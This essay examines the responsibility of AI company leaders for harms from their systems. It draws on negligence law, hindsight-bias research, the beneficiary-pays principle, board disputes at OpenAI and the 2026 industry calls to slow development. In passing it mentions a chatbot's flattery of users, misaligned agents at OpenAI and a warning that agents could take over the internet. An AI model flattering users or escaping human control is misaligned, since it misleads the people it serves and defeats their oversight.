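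But a chief executive may never have suspected anything, and Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen have argued that such a person is not to blame. If ignorance excuses people unless it is their own fault, the same must apply to the fault that caused the ignorance. If the chief executive did not know that cancelling the briefing was wrong, we can blame them only if that ignorance came from a still earlier fault, and so on. The chain can end only with someone knowingly doing wrong, and Rosen doubts that we can often be confident of finding such a moment. A chief executive who sincerely believed that good user ratings proved a chatbot safe might then be blameless.

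William FitzPatrick replied in 2008 that people can be to blame for ignorance that comes from laziness, arrogance or indifference to evidence, if they could reasonably have been expected to do better. On his view, they need not have knowingly done wrong at any point. That seems the better view of people who run large companies, since otherwise the most arrogant of them would have the best excuse. Rosen's argument is about blame, so even if it succeeds, the woman can still ask why nobody checked whether users were acting on the chatbot's flattery.

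### How bad news gets lost

A chief executive can be ignorant of a problem simply because a large company has many layers of management. If a tester's warning has to pass through four managers, and each forwards it 70% of the time, it has about a 24% chance (0.7⁴) of reaching the chief executive. None of the managers needs to be hiding anything. One might think the warning is minor, while another might reword "users may act on this" as "some feedback on tone".

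If staff can also use a hotline that has a 50% chance of reaching the top, independently of the managers, the overall chance rises to about 62%. OpenAI's board announced an anonymous hotline in March 2024. But a hotline only helps when someone realises they have something to report, and in 2026 OpenAI's staff took about two months to understand the significance of what the company's agents were doing.

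Employees sometimes bypass their managers to raise concerns. The Florida Attorney General quotes an email that Jan Leike sent to OpenAI's board while he led the superalignment team. He wrote that the company was putting product and revenue first, AI capabilities second, and alignment and safety third. Leike was in a good position to judge the company's priorities, and his complaint about them was specific, but it did not identify a defect in any model.

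Chief executives influence how many of their staff's warnings reach them. If the last three people to bring bad news lost their projects, the fourth will probably keep quiet, and the chief executive will have partly caused their own ignorance.

### What OpenAI's board heard

A board can also lack information that its chief executive has. Directors usually meet a few times a year and depend on the chief executive for much of what they know about the company. Several former colleagues have accused Altman of giving OpenAI's board false or incomplete information, which he denies.

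Altman's assurances to the board about GPT-4 at a December 2022 meeting are disputed. The Florida Attorney General also alleges that he failed to tell the board at that meeting that a product had been released without completing a required safety review. The state further alleges that in 2023 he told OpenAI's president that the company's lawyers had said a new model did not need a safety review. When asked about this, the general counsel replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression".

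Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave similar evidence in Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026) reports her testimony that Altman had wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a model to bypass the internal safety board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said no. This may be the same episode, although the two accounts differ on whom Altman told. The general counsel's reply fits either a misunderstanding or a lie.

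Other witnesses described a broader problem. CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former director, attributed the board's decision to fire Altman to a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and resistance to oversight, rather than to a single cause. The Florida complaint records that Tasha McCauley, another former director, spoke of a "toxic culture of lying". Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo in 2023 accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He later supported Altman's return in order to save the company, so his support doesn't show whether he still believed the accusation.

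Altman told the court that he rejected this portrayal of him as dishonest. The testimony came out in a case brought by a competitor, and Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how Musk's lawyers used it to attack Altman's credibility. But some of the witnesses had made similar accusations well before the trial. Some of the other evidence is weaker. The complaint, relying on *The New Yorker*, alleges that when the board urged Altman to acknowledge a pattern of deception, he replied, "I can't change my personality." One board member took this to mean that he would keep lying, but it could have meant much less.

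The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal for a committee of OpenAI's new board. It conducted dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale found that the old board had lost trust in Altman and had stated its reasons accurately. But it also found that concerns about product safety had not led to the dismissal, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

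This is some evidence that the dismissal was not a revolt over unsafe products. But the finding that the board did not have to fire Altman does not show that he was candid. OpenAI published only a summary, and the Florida Attorney General cites anonymous sources who said that nobody had written a full report. Altman said he believed that the directors who joined after his return had received oral briefings, but another anonymous source called that claim a lie.

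The court did not decide whether Altman had misled the board either. Musk had accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying its charitable purpose and enriching themselves. On 18 May 2026, a nine-person advisory jury unanimously found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted that finding and dismissed his claims. The jury never reached the question of whether Altman and Brockman had breached their duty to OpenAI's charitable mission, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that Musk said he would appeal.

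If the allegations about safety reviews are true, they are important evidence that Altman knew nobody had finished checking for defects, though not that he knew of a defect in any model. It would then be hard for him to plead ignorance of a defect that the missing review would have found. The allegations would also partly excuse the directors, who cannot insist on a review that they believe has already taken place. If Altman was passing on someone else's mistake, the fault might lie in how the company recorded its approvals.

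### When is a precaution worth its cost?

Knowing about a risk does not settle what to do about it. American lawyers often use a formula from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), which Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, describe as the standard account of reasonable care. Let *B* be the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of an injury and *L* the size of the loss. A defendant who did not take the precaution may be negligent if

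*B* < *P* × *L*

Few precautions remove a risk completely. If a precaution reduces the probability from *P*₀ to *P*₁, the test becomes

*B* < (*P*₀ − *P*₁) × *L*

Suppose delaying a launch would cost a company $20 million and reduce the chance of a $2 billion loss from 2% to 0.5%. The expected saving is 1.5% of $2 billion, or $30 million. That is more than the delay costs, so the company should wait.

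The company knows roughly what a delay costs, but it may have little idea of *P*₀. If the delay always removes three-quarters of the risk, the answer changes as follows:

| Chance of the loss without a delay | Expected saving from a delay | Worth $20 million? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | $6 million | No |
| 1% | $15 million | No |
| 2% | $30 million | Yes |
| 5% | $75 million | Yes |

The case for launching holds only if the risk is below about 1.33%. Nobody can reliably tell a 1% risk from a 2% risk in a new model, so a chief executive who wants to launch can usually find a defensible estimate below that threshold.

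This uncertainty can create a duty to investigate. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the model is fairly safe, with a 0.2% risk of the loss, and a 10% chance that it is dangerous, with a 10% risk. The average risk is 1.18%, which is slightly too low to justify the delay. But a $1 million test would show which kind of model the company has. If the model is dangerous, a delay costs $20 million and avoids an expected loss of $150 million, for a net gain of $130 million. A 10% chance of that gain is worth $13 million, thirteen times the cost of the test.

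General warnings can affect how likely the company should think it is that the model is dangerous. If the chance that it is dangerous were only 0.5%, the test would be worth $650,000 and the company could reasonably skip it. A warning about AI in general might therefore be too vague to justify a delay but still justify a test.

The company and its users may also disagree about *P*. *Efficient liability law when parties genuinely disagree* (Franzoni, 2021) compares negligence with strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it took reasonable care. In Franzoni's model, precautions depend on the injurer's estimate of the risk under strict liability and on the victim's estimate under negligence. He concludes that negligence works better when the injurer thinks harm is more likely than the victim does. In the opposite case, he favours strict liability with damages that exceed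 the victim's loss. Strict liability may therefore be the better rule for an overconfident chief executive, and negligence for a worried one with trusting users. But the model concerns honest disagreement, and a company with unpublished test results may know more than its users.

The formula also has a moral weakness, because it treats a dollar the same whoever loses it, even though the company bears the cost of delay and users bear most of the injuries. It is most useful for identifying precautions so cheap that nobody could reasonably have refused them.

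### Judging after the fact

Judges, journalists and the public all estimate *P* after they know what happened. In a 1975 experiment, reprinted in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), people read a short account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimated the chance of each of four outcomes. Those who did not know the result gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. Across 24 such comparisons, using several stories, learning of an outcome always made it seem more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In a second experiment, people told to answer as if they did not know the outcome still overestimated what they would have known.

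Attempts to repeat the second experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one success and two failures for Fischhoff's paper. The successful study had 890 participants and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference in their main comparisons, though pooling those comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12.

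Kamin and Rachlinski ran an experiment much closer to a negligence trial. They asked 76 Stanford students to consider whether a city should pay someone to watch a drawbridge in winter. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and could prevent a $1 million flood, so by the Hand formula the city needed an operator only if the annual chance of a preventable flood exceeded 10%. Some students made the decision in advance, while others acted as jurors after a flood and had to judge the city by the information it had at the time.

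Only 24% of the students deciding in advance would have hired the operator, but 56.9% of the jurors held the city liable for not hiring one. The judge warned some of the jurors about hindsight and asked them to imagine other outcomes, but 56.0% of them still held the city liable, compared with 57.7% of the other jurors. The participants were students who decided alone, so a real jury might behave differently after discussing the case. But the experiment suggests that a chief executive could be held liable for a choice most people would have approved beforehand.

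*Hindsight bias* makes a bad result seem more predictable than it was. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* distinguishes it from *outcome bias*, the tendency to assume that people who cause accidents were careless. Both would bias judgments against the chief executive in the heart-medication case.

*Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, argues that an outcome can still be evidence of how likely it was. In the example of the $1 million test, there was a 10% chance that the model was dangerous. If the loss happens, that chance rises to about 85%, because dangerous models cause most of the losses. But the chief executive did not have this evidence at launch, so it doesn't show that they should have known the model was dangerous. It is more relevant to whether they should have run the test.

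Hindsight also makes particular warnings stand out. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter's observation that a signal becomes clear after a disaster, when we know what it pointed to. Lawyers suing a chief executive will choose the email that turned out to be right, so a fair investigator should also ask for warnings about problems that never occurred. Ignoring the message about flattery is hard to excuse if it was one of three serious warnings before the launch. If it was one of 300, the chief executive may have had no way to recognise its importance, but should still be able to explain how the company decided which warnings to investigate.

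## Does profiting from a system make a chief executive answerable for its faults?

A chief executive who owns shares has a personal interest in launching a system, because delays cost the company money while users suffer most of the injuries. People draw at least three conclusions from this: profiting makes the chief executive more to blame, whoever profits should help pay for the harm even if nobody is to blame, and the money explains why the chief executive took the risk.

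### Blame and motive

Profit in itself is a poor reason to blame a chief executive. Suppose two chief executives investigate the same warning with the same care and reasonably conclude that their chatbots are safe to launch. One owns shares worth $1 billion and the other earns only a salary. If each chatbot then injures someone, the first executive has been no more careless than the second.

A profit motive can make an executive's existing fault worse. If two executives ignored the same warning, one to get medical advice to patients sooner and the other to raise the share price before selling shares, most people would blame the second more.

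A stake in the company is weak evidence of motive, because careful executives have stakes too. Suppose 95% of chief executives who cut corners on safety own many shares, and so do 90% of those who don't. Learning that an executive owns many shares then raises the odds that they cut corners by a factor of only 95/90, or about 1.06. A bonus for reaching a certain number of daily users by June would be better evidence, particularly if the executive had shortened the safety tests in May.

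Financial Express reports that some of Dario Amodei's share awards could vest only once the registration for Anthropic's stock market listing took effect. This gave him a reason to want the listing, but it is not evidence that money affected any decision about a model. When the shares began trading in November 2026, he said that Anthropic would take as long as necessary over safety and "will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The company's conduct when a delay is expensive will be better evidence of whether money affects its decisions than either the awards or the promise.

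Money is only one possible motive. Sam Altman owns no shares in OpenAI, but the Florida Attorney General alleges that the company rushed the release of GPT-4o to beat Google. If that is true, the motive may have been competition.

### Paying without being at fault

The philosopher Daniel Butt defends the *beneficiary-pays principle*, on which people who benefit from an injustice can owe something to its victims even if they were not at fault. Suppose a property developer bribes an official to move a planned road so that it runs past one café and not another. The first café's owner knew nothing about the bribe, but her trade doubles while her competitor goes bankrupt. Butt (2014), in *'A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable'*, argues that someone in her position can have a duty to help repair the injustice, even if she did not choose to benefit from it. *The Paradox of the Benefiting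 Samaritan* compares the principle to the law of unjust enrichment, which can make people give back gains they have no right to keep. Philosophers have also used the beneficiary-pays principle to argue that citizens of rich countries should help pay for climate change.

Barry and Wiens (2014) object that defenders of the principle have neglected cases where it gives implausible results. A locksmith whose business doubles after a wave of burglaries has benefited from wrongdoing, but it would be odd to say she owes the victims her profits. Similarly, a company that gains customers after a rival's chatbot injures someone does not seem to owe that person anything.

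A chief executive is less like the locksmith, since they chose to sell the product and hoped to gain from it. But the principle requires an injustice, and there may not have been one if the company took every reasonable precaution. Butt does consider extending the principle to people who benefit from another's loss without any wrongdoing. The principle also covers only gains that came from the injustice. If flattery brought a chatbot company 2% of its revenue, the principle gives no reason to hand over the other 98%.

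Most philosophers treat this duty as a matter of corrective justice, which concerns repairing a wrong done to a particular victim. *On corrective and distributive requirements* (2025) argues that the principle is defensible only as a matter of distributive justice, which concerns how a society should share benefits and burdens. On that view, a tax on AI fortunes might satisfy the duty better than a payment from one executive to one injured user.

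A simpler argument from fairness is that a company that keeps the gains when a risk pays off should not leave other people with the losses when it doesn't, even if no injustice is involved. Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025), in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, list benefit as a basis for responsibility alongside fault and the ability to prevent harm. They note that legislators seldom write it into liability rules, but think it partly explains strict liability, including some manufacturers' liability for defective products. Benefit could be a useful basis for responsibility when makers of highly autonomous technology, such as the AI bookkeeper in the earlier example, may be unable to foresee or prevent some of the harm.

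Very large risks make the fairness argument stronger, because shareholders can't normally lose more than their shares are worth. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion is considering a launch with a 99% chance of earning $100 billion and a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion of harm. For society as a whole, the expected result is a loss of $101 billion:

0.99 × $100 billion − 0.01 × $20,000 billion = −$101 billion

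The shareholders can lose only $1.5 trillion, so they expect to gain $84 billion:

0.99 × $100 billion − 0.01 × $1,500 billion = $84 billion

Anthropic told prospective investors that the damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large to insure, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Victims or taxpayers would probably bear any damages the company could not pay.

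Under a related legal idea, *enterprise liability*, a business should bear the losses its activities typically cause, as a cost of doing business. This helps explain why even a careful employer can be liable for an employee's negligence. American lawyers also use the term for a doctrine about related companies. If one company makes a dangerous product and a sister company sells it and keeps the profits, a court may let an injured person recover from the seller.

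However, courts do not always rely on profit. In *Hall v. E.I. Du Pont de Nemours* (1972), 13 children injured by blasting caps sued six manufacturers, virtually the whole American industry, without identifying which of them had made the caps. The court was willing to shift the burden of proof to the manufacturers because there was evidence that they jointly controlled the risk. These doctrines also concern businesses, and give no general reason to hold the person who runs one responsible.

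### What the five leaders stand to gain

Amodei has the best-documented stake. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, counts about 240.6 million shares and options, or roughly 1.4% of the company. At the closing price of $87.64 on 23 November 2026, that stake would be worth about $21 billion, before subtracting any shares he sold in the listing and the cost of exercising his options. His pay in 2025 was nearly $18 million, including $2.75 million for personal security. Financial Express also describes a policy that lets Anthropic recover executives' pay if it has to restate its accounts, but a harmful model would not trigger it.

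Altman's salary is about $76,000, and his wealth comes largely from investments in other companies, according to NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?*. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had a stake worth nearly $30 billion earlier in 2026. Altman now says he should have taken shares, and has called his decision not to take them a "big trust-destroying thing". He could still receive some. In September 2024, OpenAI's chair said the board had discussed giving Altman equity but had not made a decision or considered specific numbers, Fortune (2024) reported.

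Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes at Meta, according to Benzinga. Investors valued Elon Musk's SpaceX, the owner of xAI, at about $1.77 trillion when it listed in June 2026. But Meta also sells advertising and SpaceX launches rockets, so it is hard to tell how much of either man's fortune depends on AI. Much less is public about Demis Hassabis' pay and shares, since he runs only part of Alphabet.

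Leaders also gain status. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on predicting protein structures, and all five can get a meeting with almost any head of government. Status may motivate chief executives as much as money does, but they cannot transfer it to an injured user as compensation.

### Giving the gains away

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged 80% of their equity to philanthropic causes. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the Associated Press valued the combined pledges at $112 billion at the listing price of $83 a share. The company's filing describes the pledges as voluntary, revocable expressions of intent, and the founders have not settled the amounts, timing or recipients. They can't sell most of their shares at first, and some restrictions may last a year.

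Amodei explained the pledge in a January 2026 essay. He argued that people who get rich from AI have a responsibility to address its economic consequences, and warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). This is a forward-looking reason to give money away, close to the distributive reading of the beneficiary-pays principle, and it doesn't require anyone to have done wrong.

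The pledge weakens the case that money would influence Amodei's decisions, but by less than the 80% figure suggests. If a launch raises Anthropic's share price by 1%, his full stake gains about $210 million. The fifth he would keep gains about $42 million, which would still be a strong incentive for most people. Someone who wants to give away as much as possible also has a charitable reason to want a high share price.

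Giving away shares need not reduce control either. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that the single share giving the founders 50.1% of the vote on most matters carries no right to profits. A founder could give away 98% of their stake and still help decide how to vote that share. Amodei has already put 4.6 million shares into donor-advised funds, which are accounts for charitable giving, and he still votes those shares although he no longer owns them. A founder can therefore give up almost all financial benefit from the company with little loss of causal control.

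A donation also does not settle a debt to someone else. If Anthropic's software injured a woman and a founder gave $10 billion to medical research, she would still have her hospital bill. Paying people whom AI had harmed would be different. Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund and said the fund could pay groups whose jobs AI affects. But the company wholly owns the fund. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell, points out in The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* that decisions therefore stay with the company and transparency is voluntary. People owed compensation should not have to depend on the generosity of whoever owes it.

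### Dividing a $300 million loss

Suppose an AI system causes $300 million of harm. The chief executive receives 5% of the gains from the system and bears 40% of the fault, because they cut the testing short. Shorter testing got the product to customers sooner, which earned the company an extra $100 million. Full testing would have prevented $200 million of the harm.

| Method | Calculation | Chief executive's share |
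|---|---|---|
| By fault | 40% × $300 million | $120 million |
| By benefit | 5% × $300 million | $15 million |
| Returning gains from the shortcut | 5% × $100 million | $5 million |
| By fault for avoidable harm and by benefit for the rest | 40% × $200 million + 5% × $100 million | $85 million |

If losses are divided by fault, the amount a chief executive owes depends on what they did, regardless of how many shares they own. This gives them a strong reason to test properly. But investors who did nothing wrong pay nothing, even if they made a fortune, and if nobody was at fault, the victims bear the whole loss.

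Sharing by benefit works even when nobody was at fault, and it treats the harm as a cost of the business. However, a chief executive who did everything right would owe the same $15 million as one who deliberately cut the tests short.

The third method is the closest to the beneficiary-pays principle, because it covers only gains that came from the wrong. Even if everyone who profited from the shortcut returned the money, the victims would get only $100 million. The fourth seems the fairest, since it charges people for carelessness only where care would have helped. It is also the hardest to apply, because someone has to estimate what a test that was never run would have found.

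In practice, the company would usually pay, which largely divides the cost according to who benefited. If the company pays $300 million from its own funds, its value falls by about that much, and a chief executive who owns 5% of its shares loses about $15 million. Charging them another $15 million for having benefited would charge them twice. Benefit justifies a separate personal payment mainly when the company can't pay, or when the chief executive has already taken their gains out of it. Fault justifies a much larger personal share, although the law may not enforce it.

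### Who else gains

Chief executives rarely profit the most from their companies' systems. At the listing price, Amazon and Google each owned a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026), about five times the value of Amodei's stake. OpenAI's 4,000 employees receive an average of $1.5 million in stock-based pay (Fore, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, 2026). Users also benefit, since they would otherwise stop using the products.

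The benefit argument also gives strange results when a charity owns shares. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, held 26% of the company after its 2025 restructuring. If OpenAI caused a $300 million harm and people paid in proportion to their shares, the foundation would owe $78 million and Altman would owe nothing. That may be an acceptable way to spread a cost, but it would be an absurd way to judge who should answer for the decision.

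Altman plausibly gains in other ways, through influence, fame and better investment opportunities, but nobody can measure those gains well enough to apportion liability by them. A simpler explanation is that a leader without shares is answerable because of what they controlled and knew.

Companies may also object that a useful system benefits the public far more than it harms them. Suppose a product earns its maker $200 million, gives the public a further $1 billion in value and causes $300 million of harm. Society is $900 million better off, but if the company has to pay for all the harm, it loses $100 million and will probably not launch the product. Custers and colleagues accept that wider liability could discourage innovation, and this is a real drawback. But it is a reason for the public, which gets most of the value, to help compensate the injured, perhaps through a fund. It would be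 unfair to leave the injured to bear these losses themselves when everyone else benefits.

Profiting from a system is not enough by itself to make a chief executive answerable for its faults. Even Custers and colleagues, who want to give benefit more weight, say that all their bases for responsibility assume some control or influence, and Gong's test combines expected benefit with earlier control. Where a chief executive did have control, expecting to profit makes it fairer to ask them to carry the costs and harder for them to complain that those costs are excessive.

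Profiting from a system can occasionally justify a payment even when the executive is not at fault. Suppose a manager in the $300 million case had cut the tests short and hidden this from the chief executive, who innocently sold all their shares the week before the harm became public. The company's payment would then cost the chief executive nothing. They would not be to blame, but they would struggle to justify keeping the $5 million that the shortcut had earned them.

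## Do chief executives shape industry norms, or does competition bind them?

Chief executives can influence other companies as well as their own. When one publishes safety tests or rushes a launch, rivals may do the same. This influence on industry norms is a possible ground for responsibility, but chief executives can reply that competition leaves them little choice. A leader who cannot slow down without ruining the company is less responsible, but one whose proposals rivals adopt within hours can't claim to be only keeping up with them.

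### How one company's practice spreads

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which promised stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous and ruled out releasing a risky model until the safeguards were ready. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes it as the first framework of its kind, and other leading companies followed with their own. The promises at the Seoul summit and California's frontier AI law came later. Anthropic's policy gave rivals and legislators something to copy, but the company deserves only part of the credit because governments were also asking for commitments.

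In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes one way a chief executive can shape industry norms. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls the general effect a "Race to the Top". This is an anecdote, and Amodei has an interest in its being true. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi adds that applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite the practice whatever their real reasons.

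Retreats may spread in the same way. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards before it reached the third. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the third level in May 2025, and Obsolete reported that the company had not done all it had promised for the fourth. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the original promise and that its current policy set capability thresholds for the fourth level. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, had defended frameworks of this sort in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024) as early versions that companies should release, test and keep revising. That approach is reasonable for a young field, but a company that drops a promise its rivals have copied makes it easier for them to drop theirs.

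Companies also push each other to race. Amodei accepts that a leading company can pull others towards better practices more strongly, and that being in the lead "also accelerates the field". If Florida is right that OpenAI moved the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google, that is a small example of one company changing its schedule because of another's.

Rivals still make their own choices. Suppose another company copies the flattering style of the chatbot in the heart-medication case, and one of that company's users is hurt. The person who decided to copy it should answer for the harm first. The first company's chief executive might also owe an explanation, but only for their own part, and only if they could have expected the copying. If they had told investors that the whole industry would soon have to flatter users to compete, for instance, that would be evidence that they expected it.

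### Young's model of responsibility for structures

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young developed an account of responsibility for harms that arise from many people's ordinary conduct. Her main example in *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2006) is the clothing industry. A factory owner who mistreats workers is to blame, but is also trying to meet the prices and deadlines of large retailers, which compete for shoppers who want cheap clothes. Young argues that everyone who contributes to such a structure shares a responsibility to help change it, even if they broke no rules. Having this responsibility doesn't mean being to blame for past harm, and people can fulfill it only by acting with others.

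Young offers four considerations for deciding how much to expect of each person: power, privilege, interest and collective ability.

AI leaders differ in how much power they have over the structure of the industry. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, judges that Anthropic is winning the AI race, so Amodei can probably change what rivals do more than most people can. Musk is hard to overrule within his own company, but that does not oblige other companies to follow him.

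Young uses "privilege" to mean that people who benefit from a structure can usually change their behaviour without serious hardship. A founder with shares worth billions can withstand a bad quarter more easily than a junior tester can withstand losing a job. Interest is harder to apply to chief executives. Young thinks the victims of a structure share responsibility for changing it because they have the most to gain, though she isn't blaming them. Chief executives have mixed interests, since a slower race would protect them from a disaster but reduce their revenue.

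Collective ability is the ability to use existing organisations or groups. An employee who would achieve little alone can do more with others. NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down AI* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to help pace automated AI development, and that Amodei signed it too.

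Martha Nussbaum objected, in her foreword to Young's posthumous *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), that a person who keeps failing to take up a forward-looking responsibility must at some point become guilty of the failure. She seems right. If a chief executive says the industry is moving too fast and has done nothing about it a year later, it is fair to blame them for not acting.

### Industry custom is not a complete defence

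Norms also affect what counts as negligence. Following industry custom is evidence of reasonable care, and falling below it is evidence of carelessness, but neither is conclusive. The leading American authority is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), which involved a tugboat without a working radio receiver and two coal barges that sank in a gale off New Jersey. Judge Learned Hand accepted that common practice is usually prudent, but he wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must have the last word on what care requires.

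This matters especially in an industry with so few leading companies, because they could make almost any practice customary by all adopting it. Even if no other developer had tested for sycophancy in April 2025, OpenAI could not have relied on that alone. A court could still have asked what the test would have cost and what harm it might have prevented.

A chief executive who raises the standard may make slower rivals look careless. In September 2026 Altman said that OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that a step is safe, before any reinforcement learning run likely to make a model much more capable. If other companies adopt the practice, a lawyer suing a company that hasn't can ask why it didn't. A lawyer suing OpenAI can also ask whether it wrote a safety case, which gives cautious companies a reason to promise little in public.

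### What four leaders said in September 2026

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the leaders of the four biggest AI labs endorsed slower development within nine hours of each other on 12 September 2026. They did not all make the same concessions or promises.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI has been advancing drastically faster since the summer because AI now helps to build its successors. He worries that a group of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the entire internet within 6–12 months. He asks every frontier company to act as though the Hugging Face incident had happened to it, and he concedes that commercial incentives can make the risks worse. The first step of his plan, and the only one to which Anthropic committed itself, is to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" to each company.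 The second is coordination among companies in democratic countries, and the third is coordination between governments, including authoritarian ones.

Altman agreed the same day and wrote of the evaluators that "we will do the same". Two days later he went further, in a statement that The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* quotes. He conceded that the industry's older safety frameworks had focused on finished models and neglected what happens during development. He also wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", which people can cite if OpenAI later uses competition as an excuse.

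Musk replied "Dario is right," which committed his company to nothing, but he also reshared a July interview in which he had suggested that competitors review each other's models before release. Hassabis wrote that "the direction is correct" but the "details need working through", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. Sharma's *From AI race to AI brakes* (2026) explains that Hassabis linked the essay to his own July proposal for an industry-wide standards body that would test frontier models.

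Altman's promise about evaluators came so soon after Amodei's, and in such similar words, that Amodei almost certainly influenced it. The wider agreement had other causes. Altman had said in July that developers might need to slow down voluntarily, staff had been petitioning, and the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic three days before the essay, warning that the companies were "gambling with our lives".

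Later in September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's AI business, now called SpaceXAI, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They pledged to monitor whether their systems follow human intentions and to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). This commitment was more definite than the posts by the leaders of Google and SpaceXAI.

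Anthropic has done the most since, though less than Amodei recommends for everyone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, whereas he thinks 60 to 90 days would be right. It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei said helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. The evaluation organisation METR assessed Anthropic's models and reported that they were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

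Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* gives Anthropic much less credit for the delay. It notes that nobody outside the company saw the original training date or can check the new one, that Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and that it released new Claude models in September and November. These are fair objections to treating the delay as proof of restraint, but a false statement to investors would carry legal risk, so the delay itself is probably real.

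OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

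Two unnamed people told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators publish. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Anthropic says this does not accurately describe all its discussions. It says evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI says it redacts confidential information but does not seek approval over whole reports.

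### Why racing can be the best reply

The plea that no company can slow down alone has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties who each do what is best for themselves both end up worse off. Suppose companies A and B can each pace their development or race. Higher numbers are better for the company, and all of them are invented:

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
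| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A does better by racing whether B paces (4 against 3) or races (1 against 0). B is in the same position, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both paced.

These numbers reflect real pressures. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that companies tied to AI make up roughly 40% of the American stock market's value, and describes the fear that an American slowdown would hand the lead to China. However, companies created some of the pressure themselves. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic signed up to $517 billion of computing agreements in the eleven months to August 2026. Chief executives who say that such commitments force their companies to keep selling helped to choose that constraint, so it does not remove their responsibility.

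The competition may also be a different kind of game. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, describes a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which the result depends partly on how large the winner's advantage is and how harmful it would be to lose control of AI. In one of the model's four scenarios, called Trust, both sides would rather pause but each fears that the other won't.

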